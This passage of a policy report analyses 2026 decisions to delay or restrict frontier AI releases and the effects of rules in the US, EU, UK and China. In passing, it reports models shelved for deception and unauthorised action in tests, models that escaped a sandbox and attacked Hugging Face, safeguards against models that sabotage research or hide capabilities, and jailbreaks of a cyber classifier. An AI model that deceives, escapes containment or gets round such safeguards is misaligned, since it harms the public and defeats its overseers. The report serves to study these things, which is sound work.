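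The Associated Press described the same decision as a delay. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Jain's statement that the version "didn't quite meet the bar", which leaves open whether OpenAI might repair and release it. Zeff's account is more specific about the company's plans, so the table below follows it and lists GPT-6.1 Astra as unreleased.

The federal review might not have caught this model, the one release that a developer is reported to have cancelled for safety reasons in 2026. The main federal trigger, the classified benchmark in the June executive order, measures cyber capability, while OpenAI's concerns were about deception and unauthorised action. A model could be worse than its predecessor in both respects without being any better at hacking.

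Anthropic announced another set of postponements on 30 November, which press reports partly confused. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson's headline applies the six-week delay to the release, but WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, specifies that it applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, which Anthropic moved from November to January for its next model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* (2026) also distinguishes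 the training delay from the postponed launches.

Amodei did not name the postponed models or give their original dates. The pause can't have covered all of Anthropic's autumn releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company had continued to update Mythos and Fable in recent months. The 5.2 versions were out by 10 November, so the pause either began after them or applied to other models. The later training start may delay a future launch, but it is not holding back a finished model, so it does not belong in a count of releases.

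### Seven decisions in 2026

The table lists each decision separately, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appear twice, once for the terms Anthropic chose and once for the government's order. It omits later Claude models that Anthropic also offered in a public version with safeguards and a less restricted version for vetted customers, because this had become the company's usual practice.

| Model | Planned release | Actual release | Who decided | Stated reason | Change in safeguards or access | Outcome by early December |
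|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No public date; models of this class existed in February | April, to selected defenders | Anthropic | Cyber safeguards not ready | Access for cyber defence only | Public received Fable 5, a later model, on 9 June |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at launch | 9 June | 9 June | Anthropic | Misuse in cybersecurity and biology | Classifiers on Fable 5; Mythos 5 for vetted partners | Later versions keep the two levels |
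| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, suspended | Already available | Withdrawn after order of 12 June; some US access to Mythos 5 from 26 June; Fable 5 back on 1 July | Commerce Department, by order | Reported bypass of safeguards | New classifier; promises about future models | Order ended 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 | No public date | 26 June, limited; 9 July, general | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Security concerns about "Mythos-like" capability | Approved partners only for 13 days; unspecified "many changes" | Generally available |
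| GPT-6 Astra | No public date | 3 September | OpenAI | Critical cyber capability | Stronger safeguards; advanced cyber functions for a few testers | Public version refuses most exploit work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October | None | OpenAI | Deception and unauthorised action in tests | None, as there was no release | Shelved |
| Unnamed Anthropic models | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Anthropic | Misuse classifiers below the required standard | Launches wait for better classifiers | Pause announced 30 November |

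These decisions had three kinds of result. "Delay" means users received the model later or temporarily lost access to it. "Altered terms" means the model came with safeguards or access limits that lasted beyond any temporary pause. The last column covers models the developer has dropped.

| Who decided | Delay | Altered terms | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, by order | 1 | 1 | 0 |
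| OpenAI, at the government's request | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer alone | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The entries add up to nine because two decisions each had two results. The 12 June order interrupted access and led to a new classifier, and OpenAI both delayed and restricted Astra. If any of the "many changes" to GPT-5.6 strengthened its safeguards, that case should also appear under altered terms. The unnamed Anthropic models count as one delay, although Amodei referred to more than one launch.

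Only the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra clearly reduced the number of models released in 2026. Some of the models that Anthropic postponed may also slip into 2027, which would shift them to that year's total. Government intervention had no visible effect on the volume of releases. Its effect on their composition depends on whether the extra classifier for Fable 5 and the changes to GPT-5.6 made either model meaningfully safer, and there is little evidence that they did.

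The terms of access could also change after a model's release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the requests it stopped blocking were harmless. Anthropic has also expanded the programmes through which organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

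The count of five decisions by developers and two involving the government does not establish that companies are responsible for most of the holding back. It gives the same weight to a suspension that affected hundreds of millions of people as to an unnamed model that was delayed by an unknown number of weeks. It also treats each decision as if one party made it alone.

### Why voluntary restraint is a poor baseline

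The models developers held back in 2026 don't show what they would have held back without any rules, which is the baseline needed to measure a rule's effect. Developers already had legal duties that year. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January, made large developers' published safety frameworks binding. When OpenAI restricts a model under its own framework, it may be both following its own judgement and avoiding a fine.

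Developers may also show restraint because they expect a law or hope to shape one. A company that expects rules has more to gain from restraint than one that doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for federal legislation and describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following them, which the company hopes to formalise. His essay appeared less than a month after midterm elections influenced partly by voters' anger about AI, and Johnson reports that Democratic leaders in the House had promised to make regulation a priority. OpenAI confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before technology executives met President Trump at the White House. The timing doesn't show that either company acted for political reasons, and Jain's account of the test results is a sufficient explanation.

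Comparing releases before and after a law takes effect can understate or overstate the law's effect. Suppose developers would release five risky models a year if they never expected a law, but they do expect one, so they hold back two and release three. The law then takes effect and stops one more, leaving two. The comparison shows one risky release prevented, although the law and the expectation of it prevented three. If developers had instead held back the third model because of their own test results, and the law happened to take effect that year, the comparison would still show one release prevented, although the law did not cause that decision.

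Companies can also drop their commitments to hold back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped it. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Some critics had already doubted that the earlier wording would have forced a pause. People who favour looser policies argue that rigid promises can tie a company to measures that no longer help.

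Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic postponed launches and training anyway. Its written policy was a poor guide to its behaviour, but the new delays do not restore the old commitment. Amodei has said that the training delay was not a response to any specific incident and that he may extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. The company can also end it. Investors did not treat the announcement as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

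Voluntary testing has been just as changeable. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the UK's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. The institute was back among the testers for Mythos 5.2 two months later. A law requiring such access would have changed the testing of Mythos 5.1 but not of most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so a researcher who looked only at a typical release would miss its effect.

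### Cases nobody reported

The table is incomplete, and the way its entries became public suggests that other cases may have gone unreported. The press reported the request to limit GPT-5.6 and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI commented on either. Anthropic disclosed its autumn postponements in a few sentences of a long essay, without naming a model. A federal review that ended with a developer dropping its model could also stay secret.

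Every entry also comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, the two companies that attract the most attention and talk most about their own caution. Other developers may have held models back and called the decision commercial, or not mentioned it. Conversely, a company with a disappointing model may prefer to say it was too dangerous to release.

The decisions most relevant to deterrence are the hardest to see. A developer that expects trouble from officials can drop a capability during training, or never start on a model, leaving no planned release date to compare with the actual one. Carpenter and Ting had records of drugs in development, so they could count the drug candidates that firms never submitted, but there is no comparable public register of frontier AI models in training.

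## What did rules in China and Europe do to releases?

The decisions that developers made for themselves in 2026 mostly applied worldwide, which leaves little to compare them with. Rules that apply in only one market are easier to study because researchers can count the releases missing from that market, such as models that Americans can use and Europeans can't.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases of large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Other experts gave extensive feedback on the study, but it has not been formally peer reviewed.

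The dataset contains 68 late or missing releases. This total apparently counts a model twice if it was late or missing in both markets, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. On that reading, the dataset covers 750 possible releases, 375 in each market, and about 91% of them went ahead without a delay.

Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and about 15% in the UK. The other three together must have been below the 11% average in the EU. Part of the difference may be that Meta gave away the weights of many of its models, so it had less revenue to lose by leaving out a market than a company that sold access.

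Europeans rarely had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. People in the UK never did, and GovAI found one such delay in the EU, of 71 days, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. That delay affected only the web app. European developers could use the model through the programming interface on the same day as Americans, and could build products on it for other people. Claude 3 Opus was therefore not late in Europe if a release counts from the day a model first reaches outside users.

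### Why were the releases late?

The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case. They tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. In nine others, the main cause seems to have been something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The remaining three cases are in neither group.

Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in 2023 because it had not shown Ireland's Data Protection Commission its assessment of how Bard would affect people's data. CoinGeek's *Google Bard launch in EU blocked after Irish data watchdog opposition* quotes the commission's Graham Doyle, who said that the regulator was waiting for answers from Google and that Bard "will not now launch this week".

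Meta's case relies more on the company's word. CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy, recounts that in May 2024 Meta notified Europeans that it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they objected. The Irish regulator said the plan violated data protection law, and Meta paused it. The company then kept its latest multimodal Llama model, which could handle images, audio and video as well as text, out of Europe, and blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". But the regulator's objection concerned training on Europeans' posts, and Meta itself decided to withhold the model. Meta is campaigning for looser rules, which gives it a reason to blame them for a commercial decision, so the figure of 56 may be somewhat too high.

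Both cases involved the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and GovAI identifies data protection as the main regulatory barrier overall. Developers train models on text and images that include personal data, and the GDPR requires a legal basis for using that data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text models. According to the journal article *AI at Risk in the EU*, the EU AI Act is mainly about the safe technical development of AI, while the GDPR gives rights to the people whose data companies process.

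The UK kept broadly similar data protection law after leaving the EU, yet had fewer delays. The researchers attribute this to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Language may also contribute, since a model built for American users needs less adaptation for British ones.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, supervised the developers of leading models for two years. It found that many did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. In October 2026, Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* reported that ten developers, including all four in the GovAI dataset, had made or promised changes to their data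 practices. The regulator is investigating an eleventh, xAI. A count of late releases does not include these changes to how companies handle and explain data.

Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, the researchers found no publicly released model that was late or missing in either market. They suggest that the companies had become more commercial, with better legal departments and more to gain from selling everywhere, or that regulators had made the law clearer. An opinion issued by the EU's data protection authorities in December 2024 may have helped clarify the law. According to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, it discusses when a model counts as anonymous and how a developer can justify its use of personal data.

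If the opinion helped, it took more than a few months to do so. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported the following April that Meta had released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. Slaughter and May's *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI Code delayed until August* notes that the Irish regulator opened an investigation involving EU users' public posts that same month.

### Did the AI Act delay anything?

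Companies and their lawyers linked delays to the AI Act before its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. In November 2024, Taylor Wessing (2024), another law firm, listed the law cited for each of three prominent delays: the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, for Apple, the AI Act for OpenAI and the GDPR for Meta. OpenAI could not yet have breached the general-purpose duties, but it might have been preparing for them or worrying about another part of the Act.

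The GovAI researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any law other than data protection, had caused a delay. This is weak evidence that the Act has no effect, because their data include ten months in which the general-purpose duties applied but none in which the Commission could enforce them. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026).

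Early signs after that date suggest incomplete compliance more than withdrawal from the market. The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found obvious gaps even in the published summaries. Developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used, and none listed the websites it had crawled. If the models behind the 20 missing summaries were on sale in Europe, their developers had released them there without meeting the requirement.

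The best-documented interruptions to European access in 2026 came from Washington. The June order against Anthropic removed Fable 5 everywhere, including Europe, and British customers did not get GPT-5.6 until its general release on 9 July. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*, published by Information Matters, says access resumed "on Washington's schedule". *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* noted that Britain had no equivalent process and no part in drawing up the list of approved customers. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater obstacle to European access than regulation.

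Its finding of no public delays in early 2026 also leaves out models that developers were releasing to selected organisations, including Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. As developers release more of their strongest models this way, counting public releases becomes a poorer measure of what Europeans can use.

### Were the late models dangerous?

The researchers recorded when each model arrived and why some were late, but they did not test whether the late models were riskier than the others. There is little reason to expect that they were, because privacy regulators object to how a developer obtained its data or to what a product does with people's faces and voices. Neither has much to do with whether the model can help someone attack a power grid. A model trained entirely on licensed chemistry textbooks could easily pass a privacy review and still be dangerous.

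A late launch also doesn't keep a model away from determined people. Fortune's *Innovation Gap* (2025) described Europeans using virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, to reach tools that companies had blocked in Europe. Guides to getting around the restrictions on Sora, OpenAI's video generator, had spread online. An attacker can follow the same guides, so a model available only in the United States is almost as useful to a capable criminal in Europe as one launched there. The delay mainly affects ordinary customers and businesses that want to follow the terms of service.

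The comparison with the United States also misses any effect that is the same in both markets. If a developer cancels a risky model everywhere because of a European rule, the two markets don't differ and the comparison shows no effect. The same happens if the developer strengthens the safeguards for all its customers to avoid maintaining two versions. However, the comparison would count a rule as having an effect if it delayed a harmless translation model in Europe by a month.

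For these reasons, the 11% doesn't measure how much safer European rules made anyone. It doesn't measure lost economic benefit either. Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, presents the finding as evidence that data rules are "stalling AI adoption", but the researchers measured launch dates, not how many people or firms used AI. In the same article, John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, concludes more narrowly that policymakers should take delays into account when they design rules. TechRepublic reports that the consumer and privacy groups BEUC and noyb want developers to build products that protect customers' safety and privacy. In their view, a late launch can be reasonable if the product follows the law.

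Europe's experience shows that a rule can change when a model is released even if no one has the power to approve it. The Irish regulator delayed Bard by asking questions. In the developer's calculation, legal uncertainty raised *L*, the expected liability from launching on time, enough to make waiting the better choice for some models.

### Waiting for clearance in China

China's internet regulator can keep a public service from launching by not accepting its filing, and the effect on releases was clearest in 2023. Baidu, the search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot that March but opened it only to invited users and to businesses that applied through its cloud service. The public got access on 31 August, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. SenseTime and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public on the same day.

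Companies rarely finish their products on the same day, so the regulator's clearance probably determined the release date. Clearance can't explain the whole five-and-a-half-month wait, because the regulator had not published a draft of the rules when Baidu unveiled the bot. Baidu also had ordinary reasons to start with a small group of users, as OpenAI and Anthropic often do.

Filing continued to come before launch after that first group. In December 2024, Deng reported in the South China Morning Post that 11 more services registered in Beijing were "set for public release". By then filing had become routine, and the numbers have grown quickly since. In its latest count, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported that 1,245 services had completed filing at the national level by 31 October. Another 955 applications had completed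 registration, a separate procedure with local officials for products that use an already filed model.

The table combines that notice with earlier totals from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The figures for March to August are the differences between the totals before and after.

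| Period | Services filed | Total filed | Applications registered | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January and February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| March to August 2026 | 316 | 1,112 | 250 | 731 |
| September and October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

The regulator accepted about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 67 a month in September and October 2026. ABC Color notes that the filing totals do not count models or companies, since several services can use one model. Review did not stop Chinese companies from offering AI to the public. ABC Color also cites a Chinese government research centre's estimate that more than 700 million people, over half the population, were using generative AI by the end of June.

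The totals don't show how many services the regulator turned away. Its notices list acceptances and changes to existing filings, but no refusals or application dates. The published total would be 1,245 if 1,300 services had applied and the regulator had refused about 4% of them, or if 2,500 had applied and it had refused about half. The total would also be the same if another thousand developers had expected a refusal and never applied.

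Waiting times are just as hard to establish. Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024, but its Chinese filing did not cover tablets and laptops until November 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Chinese users of those devices therefore waited about two years longer than American users. Without knowing when Apple applied, outsiders cannot tell how much of that time went to the regulator's review and how much to the company's own preparations.

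Registration has grown faster than filing. There were 74 registrations for every 100 filings in 2025, and 168 for every 100 in September and October 2026. Companies may be building on models that have already been through the national procedure to avoid going through it themselves. But they would also build on these models if good ones had become cheap to rent, so the change in the ratio is weak evidence that companies are avoiding the procedure. Researchers could investigate further, because the regulator tells providers to display the name and filing number of the model they use.

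### Did the exemption favour business products or open weights?

The Interim Measures cover only services for the public in mainland China, so a company could sell to businesses or publish its weights abroad while it waited for clearance at home. The exemption does not explain every such decision, however. Baidu was already taking applications from business customers in March 2023, before the exemption existed. Business customers pay more reliably than the public and are less likely to embarrass the maker of a new chatbot, so a company might well have started with them under any rules.

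The official notices cover only public services, so a company that dropped its plans for a public chatbot and sold the model to banks instead would not appear in them.

The exemption is also narrower than it looks. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), explains that China's earlier rules on synthetic text, sound and images cover companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service. Both must file their algorithms if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A developer that sells its model to the maker of a popular app may therefore still have to file. Running a model on the user's device does not avoid review either, since three of the 133 services filed in September and October run on mobile phones.

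China's rules more plausibly favor open weights, because a developer can publish them abroad without a filing. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, both publish weights. But demand abroad is a sufficient reason to do so, so their choices don't show what they would have done if open releases had also required clearance.

Chinese officials have since moved to control this route separately. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reported. The controls would also apply to models that companies deploy abroad if the models contain restricted technology. A week later, Chinese state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the formalities for open releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax said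 its registration covered some models it had recently released and some it was about to release, so it released at least some models before completing the registration.

The commerce ministry said that companies could still export most AI technology and that it would simplify procedures for open-source releases. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* repeats a state media report that officials consulted leading companies beforehand and changed some technical entries in response to their concerns. The state outlet has an interest in presenting the process as smooth. Still, if the draft was written so that the main open-weight developers could comply quickly, two early registrations don't indicate how many releases it will prevent.

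### Political content and severe risk

A Chinese filing is mostly evidence that a service meets the state's content rules. ABC Color notes that providers must respect "core socialist values" and avoid generating prohibited material. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, sees an institutional similarity to American testing because both governments want to examine powerful models early. But he describes China's system as deeply tied to information control, while the American proposal is about national security, cybersecurity and safety.

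The two purposes can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. A chatbot that discusses forbidden political history could fail review in China even if it posed no danger to life, while a model as good at cyber exploits as the Chinese GLM-5.3 could pass. Even a complete list of Chinese refusals would therefore reveal little about risky releases unless it gave the reason for each one.

The new export controls don't fill this gap either, because they are mainly meant to keep strategically valuable technology in China. They could reduce severe risk if the technology they restrict happens to be the most dangerous, but they wouldn't reduce the risk from a model that stayed in China.

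Some Chinese experts want a review that deals with severe risks directly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) is the report of a project the two led for the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax. It treats catastrophic risks, such as loss of control over highly autonomous systems, separately from risks to the integrity of information. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. The recommendations are not binding, and the report does not represent any government's position. If China's regulator added such tests to its filing requirements and published its refusals, a refusal could be evidence about the kind of danger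 that concerns American and European officials.

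## What changed when reporting became mandatory?

China's internet regulator lists the services it accepts but not the ones it refuses. California does not refuse any models, but since 1 January 2026 SB 53 has required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Any effect of the law should therefore appear first in what developers publish, and only later, if at all, in the models they release.

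### Did developers publish more?

Two prominent models came out in spring 2025 without a timely report. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and told reporters that it was not a frontier model. That reason would not be enough under SB 53, which applies based on training compute, not on whether a model is its maker's best.

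But OpenAI was already publishing system cards for its coding models. It had one online for GPT-5-Codex by 15 September 2025, and later published cards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex (the *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*). All three models came out before the law took effect.

The pattern continued in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* appeared on 5 February, the same day as the model. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.6 that day, with a 212-page card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was online by 5 March, and the two companies later published cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Google, however, drew criticism in February for upgrading Gemini 3 Deep Think without any safety discussion. Whether Google owed California a report depends on whether the upgrade made Deep Think a new or "substantially modified" frontier model.

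Outside testing wasn't new either. The GPT-5.3-Codex card includes results from Irregular, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception and sabotage), and American and British government testers. OpenAI says it had previously given both governments access to other Codex models and GPT-5.2 Thinking.

Seven of these eleven models come from OpenAI and the other four from two other companies, so they can't show how the whole industry responded. They suggest that SB 53 mostly required what was already being done, at least at OpenAI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expected this, advising that developers already disclosing the required information in system cards would comply. The law probably matters more for a developer that would otherwise publish late or not at all, or for OpenAI the next time it would prefer not to publish.

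### Counting summaries in Europe

The EU separately requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, which allows a count across many more companies. The AI Accountability Lab searched for these summaries by hand and published its results on 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began. It found 39, graded 38 of them, and concluded from a preliminary analysis that another 20 were missing. It left out models for which enforcement starts in 2027.

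The researchers graded the summaries against the text of the AI Act and its official explanatory note, using a method from their peer-reviewed paper. Most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab also reported that many more developers had published summaries as enforcement arrived, so the deadline probably had some effect. But the summaries were hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation, and the lab found some others almost by accident. A few of the 20 may therefore exist on pages that nobody has found.

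The figure of 39 available summaries out of 59, or 66%, is not a compliance rate for models, because Google used one document for a whole family of models while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones. The lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is built on Luna, OpenAI may not have owed a second summary, although the lab intends to treat such models as separate in future.

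The count measures compliance with a transparency duty, not dangerous capabilities. A summary describes where the training data came from, which is useful to a publisher checking whether a developer copied its articles, but it does not report whether the model can write an exploit. The lab found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. That is evidence about how much Chinese companies disclose, not about how dangerous their models are.

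### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of the GPT-5.3-Codex release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. The Midas Project claimed that this rating required OpenAI to apply safeguards promised in its published framework, and that the company had not done so. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these safeguards as protection against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

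OpenAI's reply depends on how it reads the framework. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal deployment of a High cyber model needed these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

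Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know how autonomous the model was, but it conceded that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitutes such as the coding benchmark TerminalBench and on the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI thought the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI saw that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

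The stronger argument for the complaint is that OpenAI treated uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but rated the model High because it could not rule that out. For autonomy, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, the promise would have applied under the company's own reading of it.

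OpenAI would then have struggled to show that it had kept the promise. It had been monitoring staff use of its models for five months, but only after the use had taken place. The company wrote that this monitoring did not protect against harm in the way a formal report on internal safeguards would require.

SB 53 let OpenAI change the promise by publishing a revised framework, but the law does not define the "material modification" that requires one (DLA Piper, 2025). If OpenAI's note narrowed the promise, it was arguably a modification and belonged in a revised framework, but no revision was necessary if the note only explained what the framework had always meant. The legal question is therefore much the same as the factual dispute about what OpenAI originally promised.

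The Midas Project had already clashed with OpenAI. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said in 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI attributed the subpoenas to its litigation with Elon Musk. Johnston called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires companies to follow a plan they wrote themselves.

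### What the state did

The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. It has since acted against OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, but has announced no action on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint.

At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served the company with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the department was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered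 the public* (2026).

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Neither that account nor the Los Angeles Times mentions SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, far less than SB 53's maximum. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is asking for a court order changing how the company operates. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman says the suit singles out the company over a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

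SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law requires reports only of incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Reports of qualifying incidents would go to a state office, not to the public.

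The complaint and the lawsuit both concern protection against models misbehaving inside the company. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards at issue in February. This doesn't show that the missing safeguards caused the attack. Newer models carried it out, during a test for which OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that block cyberattacks.

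### Did any release change?

No reporting duty is known to have stopped, delayed or altered the release of a frontier model by itself. The closest candidate is GPT-5.3-Codex, because its report contained results that might have made a developer hesitate. In 1,375 hours of work, hired testers found six complete and 14 partial universal jailbreaks of the system that reviews cyber requests. The UK's AI Security Institute built another in about 10 hours. That jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests when allowed 200 attempts at each.

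OpenAI published all this on the day it released the model. It judged that the jailbreaks its hired testers found were "not blocking", because the reviewing system was only one of several safeguards and attackers would still face account monitoring and bans. Outsiders could use the published evidence to dispute that judgment, but only after the model was available.

OpenAI attached conditions to the release, sending some risky requests to a less capable model and asking frequent users of advanced cyber functions to verify their identity. These measures followed from its own framework, which rules out releasing a High model without safeguards, as Fortune (2026) noted at the launch. SB 53 had made that commitment binding, but OpenAI published the framework before the law existed, and nobody has shown that the release conditions would have been looser without the law.

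OpenAI's later lobbying also suggests that reporting was no great burden. The company lobbied against SB 53, but in August of the next year it asked California to go further than the bill (Fortune, 2026). It would have had less reason to ask for more if the existing duty had cost it weeks of sales for each model. However, an expert told Fortune that stricter rules could also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

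A developer can also respond by promising less. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because the company's framework named a specific safeguard and the rating that triggered it, which the group could compare with the release. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Competition is enough to explain these changes, so they aren't evidence that SB 53 caused them, but the law does make it riskier for a developer to leave a firm promise in writing.

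The complaint also depended on an outside group reading the documents closely. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that without a systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement would rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. On that view, supporters of the law would think it too early to expect fewer risky releases after one year. The paper describes basic choices that California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It also recommends that the state strengthen independent evaluation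 and make sure it hears about serious incidents. The first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027, according to the security company ObjectSecurity.

### When better reporting looks like greater risk

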